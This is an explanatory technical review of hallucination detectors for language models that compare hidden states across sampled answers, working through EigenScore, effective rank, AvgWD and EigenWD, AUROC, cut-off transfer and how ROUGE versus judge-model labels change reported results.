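# Do hidden-state consistency signals for hallucination detection transfer across models, datasets and sampling temperatures?

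## What these detectors do, and what it would mean for them to transfer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers are false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations, and hallucination detection is the task of estimating whether a given answer is wrong. One family of detectors asks the model the same question several times and measures how closely the model's internal vectors for the different answers agree. These detectors treat wide disagreement as evidence of an error. Research groups have reported good results with this signal on particular models and question sets. People can rely on it outside those experiments only if it still works when the model, questions or sampling settings change.

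The word "hallucination" has no agreed definition. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 distinct frameworks for it, and uses the word for any error a model makes. Here it means an answer that is factually wrong or unsupported. Most experiments simplify this further by having a script or a second model compare the answer with a reference answer and mark it correct or incorrect.

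Orgad and colleagues also define the task precisely. Given a model, a prompt and the model's response, the detector has to predict whether the response is correct. It may use anything the model computes internally, but no search engine and no other model. The response being checked is the judged answer. Some well-known detectors do use another model to compare answers, but they still don't look anything up.

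In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation", a narrower term than hallucination, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right mutation (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), under identical instructions. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently because it learned them from bad training data. Disagreement between answers is a natural sign of confabulation but a poor sign of learned error. The usual tests nevertheless score detectors on catching both.

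### Hidden states, sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 2 7B). Each layer outputs a list of several thousand numbers for the token, called its hidden state at that layer. Many detectors use the hidden state of an answer's last token because it depends on all the tokens before it, so it can carry information about the whole answer.

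To write the next token, the model turns the final hidden state into a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary. Sampling converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.51 at $T = 2$. By convention, $T = 0$ means always taking the top token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time. The model divides the scores by $T$ after it has computed the hidden state, so temperature affects later hidden states only through the tokens the model samples.

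### Why disagreement might indicate error

All the sampling methods are based on the idea that a model will repeat an answer it has learned and will vary its answer if it hasn't learned one. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking for the capital of France. A model that has learned the answer outputs Paris each time, while one that hasn't might output Naples, Rome and Berlin.

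"Knows" here describes how a model distributes probability over possible continuations, as *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains. Training text mentions Lionel Messi often, so after "Lionel Messi is a" the model puts most of its probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many professions may be about equally likely, and whichever one the model draws is probably false. Repeated sampling can reveal this because the draws differ.

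Ten-answer samples from LLaMA-7B, printed in *INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), show the assumption both holding and failing. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", the model named Douglas MacArthur, Elvis Presley, Robin Williams, Robert F. Kennedy and Dwight Eisenhower on different draws. Its judged answer, MacArthur, was wrong (the reference answer is Dylan Thomas). Asked what the German princes who chose the Holy Roman Emperor were called, it repeated "electors", which is right. But asked who had won the most Stanley Cups, it repeated "the detroit red wings", which is wrong. The detector gives the last two cases exactly the same score, and no method that uses only agreement could separate them.

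So the assumption is a statistical tendency. How well it holds depends on what share of a model's errors are arbitrary, and that share may differ between models and between sets of questions.

### Comparing text, reading one answer, comparing vectors

The simplest way to use the assumption is to compare the answers as text. SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, takes a main response at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then scores each sentence of the main response by how poorly the other responses support it. One variant uses a separate model trained to recognise contradictions and averages the probability that each sampled response contradicts the sentence. Another asks a language model whether each sampled response supports the sentence. On 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, this second variant's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings of factuality,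 compared with at most 0.58 for scores based on GPT-3's token probabilities. The method only requires asking the question again, so it works on models whose internals are private. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) also checks one deterministic response against varied ones, using a word-sequence variant of the score.

Semantic entropy deals with a nuisance in text comparison, namely that "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings but mean the same. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 and group them by meaning: two answers go together if, in the context of the question, each implies the other. A language model makes that judgement. They then compute the entropy over the groups,

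$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\,\log P(c)$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. In the simplest version this is just the fraction of sampled answers in the group. Ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0. A split of seven, two and one gives about 0.80 (with natural logarithms), and ten different meanings give 2.30. The judged answer comes from a separate draw at temperature 0.1, so the detector measures variety at one temperature in order to predict the correctness of an answer generated at another. The grouping step can go wrong too. When some answers gave the exact date on which the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service and others only the year, the method treated them as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was arguably none.

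Probes, by contrast, use the hidden states of a single answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict a label. An early one, by Azaria and Mitchell, is a network with three hidden layers that classifies statements as true or false. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, to keep it from merely learning the topic. Many later probes are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the hidden-state vector's entries. Probes take little compute to run, but training them requires answers already marked right or wrong, and the learned weights may reflect peculiarities of those examples. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred only between tasks requiring similar skills.

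Kossen and colleagues use a hybrid method that trains a linear probe to predict from one answer's hidden state whether semantic entropy would be high or low. The training targets come from sampling, so the method needs no correctness labels. Once trained, the probe avoids the five- to tenfold increase in computation from drawing extra answers for every question.

Hidden-state consistency methods sample several answers to the same question, as SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy do, but compare the model's internal vectors, which probes also use. Chen and colleagues draw ten answers at temperature 0.5, take the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer, and compute EigenScore, a number that rises as the ten vectors spread apart. They argue that turning hidden states into words discards information about meaning, and that comparing the vectors directly avoids running a second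 model to judge which answers agree. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also uses the last token and the middle layer, but measures the spread by the effective rank of the matrix of vectors. Any such measure is a consistency score, and by the usual convention a high score means that the answers disagree and an error is suspected.

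| Method | What it reads | Extra sampled answers per question | Correctness labels needed for the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | Text | 20 | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text, optionally token probabilities | 10 | None |
| Hidden-state consistency | Hidden states | Usually 10 | None |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | None in use; 10 per training question | None |
| Correctness probe | Hidden states | None | Yes |

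In practice, reading hidden states requires the model's weights or a provider willing to expose those states. Chen and colleagues call this a critical limitation of their method. The number of samples depends partly on the compute budget. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) matched the detection quality of the original semantic entropy method with 59% of the samples by estimating the entropy more efficiently.

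### What AUROC measures

Nearly all studies in this literature evaluate detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

The second column below gives invented scores for three wrong answers and three correct ones. The wrong answer has the higher score in eight of the nine pairs of one wrong and one correct answer (the exception is C against D), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Now suppose a change in the setting raises every score by 0.6.

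| Answer | Score before | Flagged at −1.7? | Score after | Flagged at −1.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | −1.4 | Yes | −0.8 | Yes |
| B (wrong) | −1.6 | Yes | −1.0 | Yes |
| C (wrong) | −2.0 | No | −1.4 | Yes |
| D (correct) | −1.8 | No | −1.2 | Yes |
| E (correct) | −2.2 | No | −1.6 | Yes |
| F (correct) | −2.6 | No | −2.0 | No |

The six answers stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.89. But a cut-off of −1.7, which caught two of the three errors with no false alarms before the change, now also flags two of the three correct answers. If the scores had fallen by 0.6 instead, the same cut-off would have flagged nothing, and the AUROC would still have been 0.89.

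The same holds for any change to the scores that preserves their order. Wang and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing the metric, which they call "agnostic to the absolute scale" of the scores. That is a sensible choice for comparing detectors whose scores come in different units. However, a detector can have a high AUROC on every dataset even if a cut-off that works on one dataset fails on all the others.

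Mixing settings can also lower the AUROC. A service handling two kinds of question would pool the six answers from before the change with the six from after it. The detector then rates the wrong answer as more suspect than the right one in only 29 of 36 pairs, an AUROC of 0.81. It still orders each batch as well as before, but it now also has to compare answers across batches, and the shift in scores makes some of those comparisons wrong.

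### Three kinds of transfer

Transfer can therefore mean at least three things. The first is ranking transfer, where the score still places wrong answers above correct ones after the model, questions or temperature change. AUROC recomputed in the new setting measures this. Ranking transfer is enough for some uses, such as when an editor has time to check the fifty most suspicious answers in a batch.

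Threshold transfer means that a cut-off chosen in one setting keeps the same rates of missed errors and false alarms in another. A system that must decide whether to show or withhold each answer as it arrives depends on this. Scores can fall close to the cut-off. Chen and colleagues use an EigenScore cut-off of −1.74 for LLaMA-7B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Their printed examples include a correct answer at −1.85 and a wrong one at −1.69. If all scores rose by 0.15, the correct answer would be flagged as an error, and if they fell by 0.15, the wrong answer would be missed.

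Even if a detector's threshold transfers perfectly, the share of its flags that are correct still depends on how many of the answers are wrong. For a detector that catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of correct ones, 80% of flags are correct when half the answers are wrong, but only about 31% are when a tenth of the answers are wrong.

Configuration transfer concerns the settings chosen before computing any score: which layer and token to read, how many answers to sample and at what temperature, and the size of the small regularisation constant that keeps the EigenScore calculation stable. Chen and colleagues found that, on LLaMA-7B, hidden states from the shallow and final layers gave markedly worse detection than those near the middle. Whether the middle layers also work best in a model with a different design has to be tested.

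The second and third kinds of transfer are easy to overlook because authors describe consistency scores as training-free. That is accurate in that the scores have no fitted weights, so they cannot fail on new data by having overfitted those weights to a training set. But they still have settings, and a detector still needs a cut-off to classify an answer. Chen and colleagues chose their cut-off by maximising the geometric mean of the detection rate and the share of correct answers left unflagged, which requires labels showing which answers were correct.

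The standard experiment tests the three kinds of transfer very unequally. Wang and colleagues tested effective rank on three models and four question sets. It had the highest AUROC in eight of the twelve combinations, though its average lead over semantic entropy was only 0.002 to 0.005, depending on the model. Because they kept the layer, temperature and number of samples fixed, the results are evidence that the ranking holds up on more than one model and question set under one configuration. They do not show whether another configuration would have done better on a given model. They also do not show whether one cut-off would have worked for all twelve combinations, because AUROC was computed separately for each.

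It is an open question whether a consistency score still ranks wrong answers above correct ones after a single change, such as a higher temperature, a move from trivia to medical questions, or a different model. If it does, it still has to be shown that the old cut-off keeps its error rates and that the old settings remain close to the best available, without using new labelled answers to adjust either.

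## How the scores are computed, and what each takes from the model

EigenScore, effective rank and two newer consistency scores, AvgWD and EigenWD, differ in which hidden states they use and how they reduce them to a single number. These choices determine when scores from different models can be compared.

### EigenScore

Chen and colleagues put the last-token, middle-layer vectors of the K = 10 sampled answers into the columns of a matrix $Z$ with $d$ rows, $d$ being the length of a hidden state. From $Z$ they compute a ten-by-ten matrix:

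$$\Sigma = Z^\top J_d Z, \qquad J_d = I_d - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$$

The matrix $J_d$ subtracts from each vector the average of its own $d$ entries. Each entry of $\Sigma$ is then the inner product of two answers' vectors, which is large when both vectors are long and point the same way. EigenScore is the average logarithm of this matrix's eigenvalues, after adding a small constant $\alpha = 0.001$ to the diagonal:

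$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I_K) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

The eigenvalues measure how far the set of vectors extends along K perpendicular directions. If all the answers' vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue is large and the others are close to zero. The score rises when the vectors point in different directions, because more of the eigenvalues are then sizeable. Without $\alpha$, a single zero eigenvalue would make the score minus infinity.

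In the Stanley Cup example, where LLaMA-7B gave "the detroit red wings" every time, one printed eigenvalue is 5.235, the other nine are 0.001, and the score is −2.63. The score must have been computed with base-10 logarithms, because natural logarithms would give −6.05. The published cut-off of −1.74 is therefore in base-10 units. The choice of base doesn't change how the answers rank, but anyone who applied −1.74 to natural-log scores would flag none of the printed examples.

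The nine eigenvalues at exactly 0.001 come from repeated answers. Identical answers to the same prompt have identical hidden states, so the number of eigenvalues above the 0.001 floor can't exceed the number of distinct wordings. In the printed examples the two numbers are equal. When asked where the body best absorbs iron, for example, the model gave ten answers with seven distinct wordings, and seven eigenvalues are above the floor. Each eigenvalue at the floor adds log(0.001)/10, or −0.3, to the score.

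Much of EigenScore is therefore a count of different wordings, weighted by how far apart their vectors are. When the model alternated between "substitute" and "a substitute", the score was −2.40 instead of about −2.63. When asked when the Catholic Church stopped saying mass in Latin, the model gave 1969 in nine of ten answers but worded them in several ways, and the score was −1.59. The score was −1.61 for the quotation question, where the model named five different people. Chen and colleagues' own examples suggest that comparing vectors only reduces the problem of equivalent phrasings, although they argue that it effectively solves it. The judged answers to the mass and quotation questions were both marked wrong, so the high scores did no harm in those cases, but a correct answer phrased in six ways could get the same score.

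The constant $\alpha$ is a numerical safeguard, but it also sets how much each repeated string lowers the score. At $\alpha = 0.001$, the iron question scores −1.40 and a question about the second book in a fantasy series scores −1.41. Recomputing both from the printed eigenvalues with $\alpha = 0.01$ gives −1.07 and −1.01, which reverses their order. The iron question has one more distinct wording but several small eigenvalues, which count for less when $\alpha$ is larger.

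### Is EigenScore a differential entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify the formula by saying it represents the differential entropy of the answers' vectors. Differential entropy extends ordinary entropy to continuous quantities. For a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $C$, it equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det C$ plus a constant, so a wider spread means higher entropy.

The covariance in that formula describes how vectors vary around their mean from one draw to the next, so estimating it would mean subtracting the average answer vector from every answer. $J_d$ instead centres within each vector and leaves in place whatever the ten answers have in common. The Stanley Cup example confirms this. Its ten identical answers don't vary at all, so centring across the answers would put all ten eigenvalues at the floor and give a score of exactly −3, not −2.63.

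The Gaussian reading has other difficulties. Ten points can't span a space of several thousand dimensions, so their covariance matrix has a determinant of zero. Also, a model that can repeat an answer word for word puts positive probability on single points, and such a distribution has no finite differential entropy. In both cases the finite value comes from $\alpha$. EigenScore is more accurately the logarithm of the volume of the box whose edges are the K vectors drawn from the origin.

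EigenScore can therefore rise even when the answers move no further apart. Suppose two answers have vectors $m + e$ and $m - e$, where $m$ is what they share and $e$, perpendicular to $m$, is where they differ. The eigenvalues are $2|m|^2$ and $2|e|^2$, before adding $\alpha$. Doubling the length of $m$ raises the score by 0.69 in natural logarithms, although the distance between the answers is still $2|e|$. With ten answers, the shared part mostly affects one eigenvalue in ten, so the same doubling adds only about 0.06 in base-10 units. This is a small increase, but slightly larger than the 0.05 gap between the −1.74 cut-off and the wrong answer at −1.69. The entropy argument is therefore not a valid derivation of the score, but the score can still rank answers well, which experiments must test.

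### Effective rank

Wang and colleagues put the same kind of vectors into a matrix $A$, without subtracting anything, and compute its singular values $\sigma_i$, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. They then divide the singular values by their sum, take the entropy, and exponentiate it:

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad \mathrm{erank}(A) = e^{H}$$

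The result is 1 when all the vectors point in the same direction, and K when they are all perpendicular to each other and equally long. No regularising constant is needed because a singular value of zero adds nothing to the entropy.

Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the "effective number of semantic categories", which is too literal. Ten paraphrases of a single answer, with vectors of equal length and a cosine of 0.99 between every pair (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular), have an effective rank of 2.77. Two unrelated answers, each repeated five times, with perpendicular vectors of equal length, have an effective rank of exactly 2. The set with one meaning scores higher because its nine small singular values, each only about 3% of the largest, together make up 22% of the sum of all ten.

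### What happens when the vectors get longer

Nothing obliges two models to produce hidden states of the same length. The effect of length is easiest to see with two answers whose vectors have squared length $s$ and cosine $r$. (Assume that each vector's entries average zero, so that $J_d$ changes nothing.) The eigenvalues in EigenScore are then

$$\lambda_1 = s(1+r) + \alpha, \qquad \lambda_2 = s(1-r) + \alpha$$

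With natural logarithms and $\alpha = 0.001$, the scores are:

| Relation between the two answers | EigenScore, s = 1 | EigenScore, s = 100 | Effective rank, any s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical (r = 1) | −3.11 | −0.80 | 1 |
| Nearly identical (r = 0.99) | −1.91 | 2.65 | 1.28 |
| Unrelated (r = 0) | 0.00 | 4.61 | 2 |

Suppose that one model's vectors have $s = 1$ and another's have $s = 100$. A nearly identical pair in the second model scores 2.65, and an unrelated pair in the first scores 0.00, so any cut-off that flags the unrelated pair also flags the nearly identical one. This example uses a tenfold difference in length to keep the numbers round, but the order reverses even if the second model's vectors are only about 2.7 times as long as the first's.

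Within one model, the ranking would survive if every score rose by the same amount. The table shows that this isn't quite what happens. Going from $s = 1$ to $s = 100$ adds about 4.6 to the scores of the two non-identical pairs but only 2.3 to that of the identical pair, whose second eigenvalue stays at the floor. In general, multiplying every vector by $c$ gives

$$E_{\alpha}(cZ) = 2\log c + E_{\alpha/c^2}(Z)$$

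The first term shifts all scores by the same amount, so it does not change the AUROC. The second term is the score the original vectors would have with a different $\alpha$, which can reorder answers, as in the iron question. A model with longer hidden-state vectors therefore effectively has a smaller regularisation constant, even if the code still sets it to 0.001.

Length also varies between questions within one model. The printed eigenvalues imply a mean squared length of about 0.52 for the Stanley Cup answers and 0.39 for the fantasy-series answers.

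Scaling all the vectors by the same factor doesn't change effective rank, because dividing by the sum cancels the factor, but differences in length between answers to the same question do affect it. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length have an effective rank of 2. If one is ten times as long as the other, the effective rank drops to 1.36, not far above the value for the nearly identical pair.

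### AvgWD and EigenWD

EigenScore and effective rank both represent each answer with a single vector. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, object that in longer answers the uncertainty may lie in particular names, numbers or steps, which a single vector can obscure. They instead keep the middle-layer hidden state of every token in the answer except the end marker. To save computation, they use one fixed random projection to reduce each vector to 128 numbers.

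An answer is now a cloud of points, and two answers may have different numbers of points. Ding and colleagues compare the clouds by optimal transport. Give every token in answer $i$ a weight of $1/m_i$, where $m_i$ is its number of tokens, and do likewise for answer $j$. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much weight to move from each token of the first answer to each token of the second. The distance between the answers comes from the cheapest plan:

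$$D_{ij} = \sqrt{\min_P \sum_{t,u} P_{tu}\,\lVert z_{i,t} - z_{j,u}\rVert^2}$$

The row sums of $P$ must equal the first answer's weights, and the column sums must equal the second's. For example, suppose one answer has tokens at positions 0 and 4 on a line, the other has tokens at 1 and 5, and each token has weight ½. Moving each token one step gives a weighted sum of squared distances of ½ + ½ = 1. Moving 0 to 5 and 4 to 1 would give 17, so the distance is the smaller value, 1.

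Ten answers make 45 pairs, and AvgWD is the mean of their 45 distances:

$$\mathrm{AvgWD} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} D_{ij}$$

EigenWD uses the same distances but measures their pattern. Ding and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the distance matrix itself mainly reflect its overall scale, so they first turn distances into similarities with a Gaussian kernel:

$$G_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2(b^2+\epsilon)}\right)$$

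The bandwidth $b$ is the median of the positive distances for that question, and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. If all the distances are zero, $b$ is set to 1. After adding a small $\alpha$ to the diagonal of $G$, they compute its eigenvalues and take

$$\mathrm{EigenWD} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^{p}\right)^{1/p}}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i^2\right)^{1/2}}, \qquad p = 0.1$$

This ratio is 1 when a single eigenvalue is non-zero and increases as the eigenvalues become more equal.

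Doubling all the hidden states doubles AvgWD but leaves EigenWD essentially unchanged, because the median distance doubles too and the similarities stay the same. A pair of answers at the median distance always has a similarity of about 0.61, whatever the median is, so EigenWD contains almost no information about how far apart the answers are overall.

Three invented sets of ten answers illustrate the differences. Each answer has a single token with a vector of length 1, so the transport distance between two answers is the distance between their vectors. EigenScore uses base-10 logarithms, and $\alpha$ is 0.001 in both formulas that use it.

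| Ten sampled answers | EigenScore | Effective rank | AvgWD | EigenWD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paraphrases, cosine 0.99 between all pairs | −1.66 | 2.77 | 0.14 | 8.25 × 10⁸ |
| Two unrelated answers, five exact copies of each | −2.26 | 2.00 | 0.79 | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| Ten unrelated answers, cosine 0 between all pairs | 0.00 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 8.25 × 10⁸ |

Only AvgWD ranks the three sets as a person comparing their meanings would. EigenScore, effective rank and EigenWD all rank the paraphrases above the two competing answers, and EigenWD gives the paraphrases the same score as ten unrelated answers. Real answers are never this symmetrical, and real paraphrases usually form clusters of unequal tightness, so the table shows what the formulas can do, not how often they do it. It also doesn't show that AvgWD is the better detector, because a model's vectors for two wordings of one fact may be far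 apart.

EigenWD's very large values come from the exponent. With $p = 0.1$, the score's upper bound is $K^{9.5}$, about 3.2 billion for ten answers. The small exponent also makes the score very sensitive to $\alpha$. Because 0.001 raised to the power 0.1 is 0.50, an eigenvalue at the floor counts half as much in the sum as an eigenvalue of 1. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 0.000001 would cut the score in the table's middle row from about 12 million to about 270,000. Ding and colleagues describe $\alpha$ only as small, which is enough to reproduce the idea but not to reuse a cut-off.

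They also prove that small changes to the hidden states cause only small changes to the scores. For AvgWD, if the root-mean-square shift of the token vectors is at most $\varepsilon$ in every answer, the score changes by at most $2\varepsilon$. This bound is in the model's own units of distance, so it limits the effect of noise in the vectors but does not cover a second model whose vectors are larger throughout. The corresponding result for EigenWD assumes a fixed bandwidth $b$, but the actual procedure recomputes $b$ for each question.

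### Why removing scale does not fix the cut-off

The four scores respond differently to rescaling, and each depends on settings that have to be chosen, including K, the sampling temperature and the layer.

| Score | Effect of multiplying all vectors by c | Further settings |
|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | Shifts by 2 log c, with the relative size of α also changing | Token to read, α, base of the logarithm |
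| Effective rank | None | Token to read, number of layers |
| AvgWD | Multiplied by c | Random projection |
| EigenWD | None, apart from the tiny ε | Random projection, bandwidth rule, α, p |

Scale invariance helps a cut-off transfer because it removes one source of variation in the scores. If two models differed only in the scale of their hidden states, the same effective-rank cut-off would have identical error rates on both, while an EigenScore or AvgWD cut-off would need adjusting.

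But models may also differ in the angles between their vectors. Suppose two paraphrases typically have a cosine of 0.9 in one model. In another, all vectors share a large common component, so even unrelated answers have a cosine of 0.95. The paraphrases then have an effective rank of 1.62, and the unrelated answers 1.49. No single cut-off can flag the unrelated answers and pass the paraphrases, even though vector length has no effect here. Subtracting the average answer vector would remove some of the common component, but neither EigenScore nor effective rank does this.

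Changing K also changes the scores. If all the answers are paraphrases, with a cosine of 0.99 between any two, their effective rank rises from 1.28 for two answers to 2.77 for ten and 4.44 for twenty, even though the pairwise agreement stays the same. When all the answers are identical, EigenScore instead falls as K grows, from −2.63 at K = 10 to −2.80 at K = 20 for vectors as long as those in the Stanley Cup example. Of the four scores, only AvgWD has an expected value that doesn't depend on K, because it averages over pairs, though a larger sample does make it less noisy.

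One could instead convert a raw score into its rank within a reference distribution. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, do this for a score based on the entropy of each token's probabilities, so that the result always lies between 0 and 1. The reference distribution still has to come from somewhere, and in their experiments it came from the same model and question set as the answers under test. (The EigenScore and effective-rank baselines in their comparison use vectors from a separate text encoder, so they are not hidden-state scores in the present sense.)

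### How much the layer and the number of answers matter

Chen and colleagues tested the choice of layer on LLaMA-7B with CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. Shallow and final layers gave weak results, and the last token's vector at the middle layer worked better than an average over all the answer's tokens. They tested K with the same model on Natural Questions, using 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 answers. Detection improved up to about 15 answers and then levelled off. They recommend 20 as the best compromise between accuracy and computation, although their main results use 10.

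On their three models and four question sets, Wang and colleagues compared the middle layer, the middle five layers, the last layer and the last five. Using five layers puts 50 vectors into the matrix instead of 10. These are the average AUROCs for effective rank, the last figure for Mistral being the mean of the four published values:

| Model | Middle, K = 10 | Middle five, K = 10 | Last, K = 10 | Last five, K = 10 | Middle, K = 15 | Middle, K = 20 |
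|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B chat | 0.764 | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Llama-2 13B chat | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.760 | 0.761 | 0.759 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.777 | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.770 | 0.778 | 0.788 |

The best option differs for each model, but the average differences are small. Choosing the middle layer because it was best on Llama-2 7B would lower average AUROC by about 0.005 on Llama-2 13B and by less than 0.001 on Mistral, compared with each model's best option. This is limited but encouraging evidence that configurations transfer. Differences can be larger on single question sets. For Llama-2 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC is 0.788 with the middle layer and 0.763 with the last five.

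The last layer did poorly for Chen and colleagues but almost as well as the middle one here. The two experiments used different scores, models, questions and temperatures, any of which could explain the difference. The results of Ding and colleagues hint that the scores are responsible. On Qwen3-8B with ten answers, moving from the middle to the last layer lowered AvgWD's average AUROC from 0.701 to 0.673, but EigenWD's only from 0.690 to 0.687. So the two scores that depend on vector length got worse in the last layer, while the two that ignore it changed little. This would be expected if lengths vary more from question to question in the last layer. The pattern doesn't always hold, though, since AvgWD averaged 0.717 with either layer on Llama-3.1-8B at temperature 0.3.

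Raising K from 10 to 20 answers improved the average for effective rank by 0.004 to 0.019 on all three of Wang and colleagues' models. EigenScore gained 0.002 to 0.019. On Qwen3-8B, AvgWD gained 0.004 and EigenWD 0.006. These gains are small for twice the sampling, and the number of pairwise transport distances to compute more than quadruples, from 45 to 190.

The results for single question sets are much less regular. With Llama-2 13B on Natural Questions, effective rank scored 0.728 with 10 answers, 0.702 with 15 and 0.718 with 20. With Mistral on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, it scored 0.721, 0.695 and 0.743. There is no obvious reason for 15 answers to be worse than both 10 and 20, so swings of 0.02 to 0.05 are probably due to chance in the sampling or the questions. With 10 answers, effective rank's average lead over EigenScore was 0.002 to 0.006, which is too small to establish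 which formula is better when the tables have no error bars.

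## How correctness labels and answer length shape the reported results

The method researchers use to decide which answers are wrong affects the results much more than the choice of scoring formula. On one model and question set, labeling correctness with a language-model judge instead of a word-overlap rule lowers EigenScore's AUROC by 0.20, even though the answers and their scores stay the same.

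### Three ways to mark an answer

The usual word-overlap rule is ROUGE-L, which comes from research on summarisation. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both the answer and the reference, even with other words in between. If that sequence has $L$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then

$$F = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

The answer counts as correct if $F$ is above a cut-off. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 in their main experiments. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of hallucination detectors, used 0.3.

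One of its examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, with "1813" as the reference. The model answered, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches, so $F$ is 2/13, or 0.15, and the rule marks a correct answer wrong. Even an answer that contains the whole reference fails once it is long enough:

| Cut-off | Answer must be shorter than | Longest passing answer to a one-word reference |
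|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 times the reference | 5 words |
| 0.5 | 3 times the reference | 2 words |
| 0.7 | 1.9 times the reference | 1 word |

ROUGE-L can also mark a wrong answer as correct. For example, "23 episodes" scored against the reference "24 episodes" gives $F = 0.5$, which is above a cut-off of 0.3.

Chen and colleagues also tried embedding similarity. A separate model turns the answer and the reference into vectors, and the answer counts as correct if their cosine is above 0.9. This handles synonyms better in principle, but the vector for the long answer above also represents Jane Austen and publication, so its cosine with the vector for "1813" may be below 0.9. *The Illusion of Progress* tested BERTScore, a related measure that compares embeddings word by word, and found that it agreed with a judge model's labels less well than ROUGE did.

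A judge model takes the question, the reference and the answer as input and labels the answer correct or incorrect. It can accept the long answer about *Pride and Prejudice* despite the added details, which don't change the date. Its likely mistake with long answers is to accept one that has the right date but a false detail elsewhere.

To check the labels, three people marked 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without supporting documents. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply the following counts:

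| | ROUGE | Judge model (GPT-4o mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers marked wrong, out of 70 | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers marked wrong, out of 130 | 100 | 24 |

Many of these answers were chosen because ROUGE and the judge disagreed on them, so neither error rate applies to answers in general. The judge was much closer than ROUGE to human opinion on the disputed answers, but it still rejected some answers that people accepted.

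### Replacing ROUGE with a judge

The main experiment used two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and three question sets. For each question, the researchers drew ten answers at temperature 1.0 to compute the scores and one at temperature 0.1 to be judged. They then computed each detector's AUROC twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with the judge's. These are the results when the prompt contained no example answers:

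| Model and question set | EigenScore, ROUGE | EigenScore, judge | Semantic entropy, ROUGE | Semantic entropy, judge | Answer length, ROUGE | Answer length, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.834 | 0.616 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.720 | 0.638 | 0.707 | 0.705 | 0.777 | 0.622 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.832 | 0.760 | 0.691 |
| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.934 | 0.634 |
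| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.803 | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.701 | 0.860 | 0.624 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.929 | 0.673 |

When the judge's labels replace ROUGE labels, EigenScore on NQ-Open falls by 13.0 points with Llama and 20.4 with Mistral. The paper reports the Mistral drop as 30.4% because it divides by the lower score. Semantic entropy falls by at most 10.7 points, and it rises by 6.3 with Llama on TriviaQA. EigenScore leads in five of the six rows with ROUGE labels, but semantic entropy leads in all six with the judge's.

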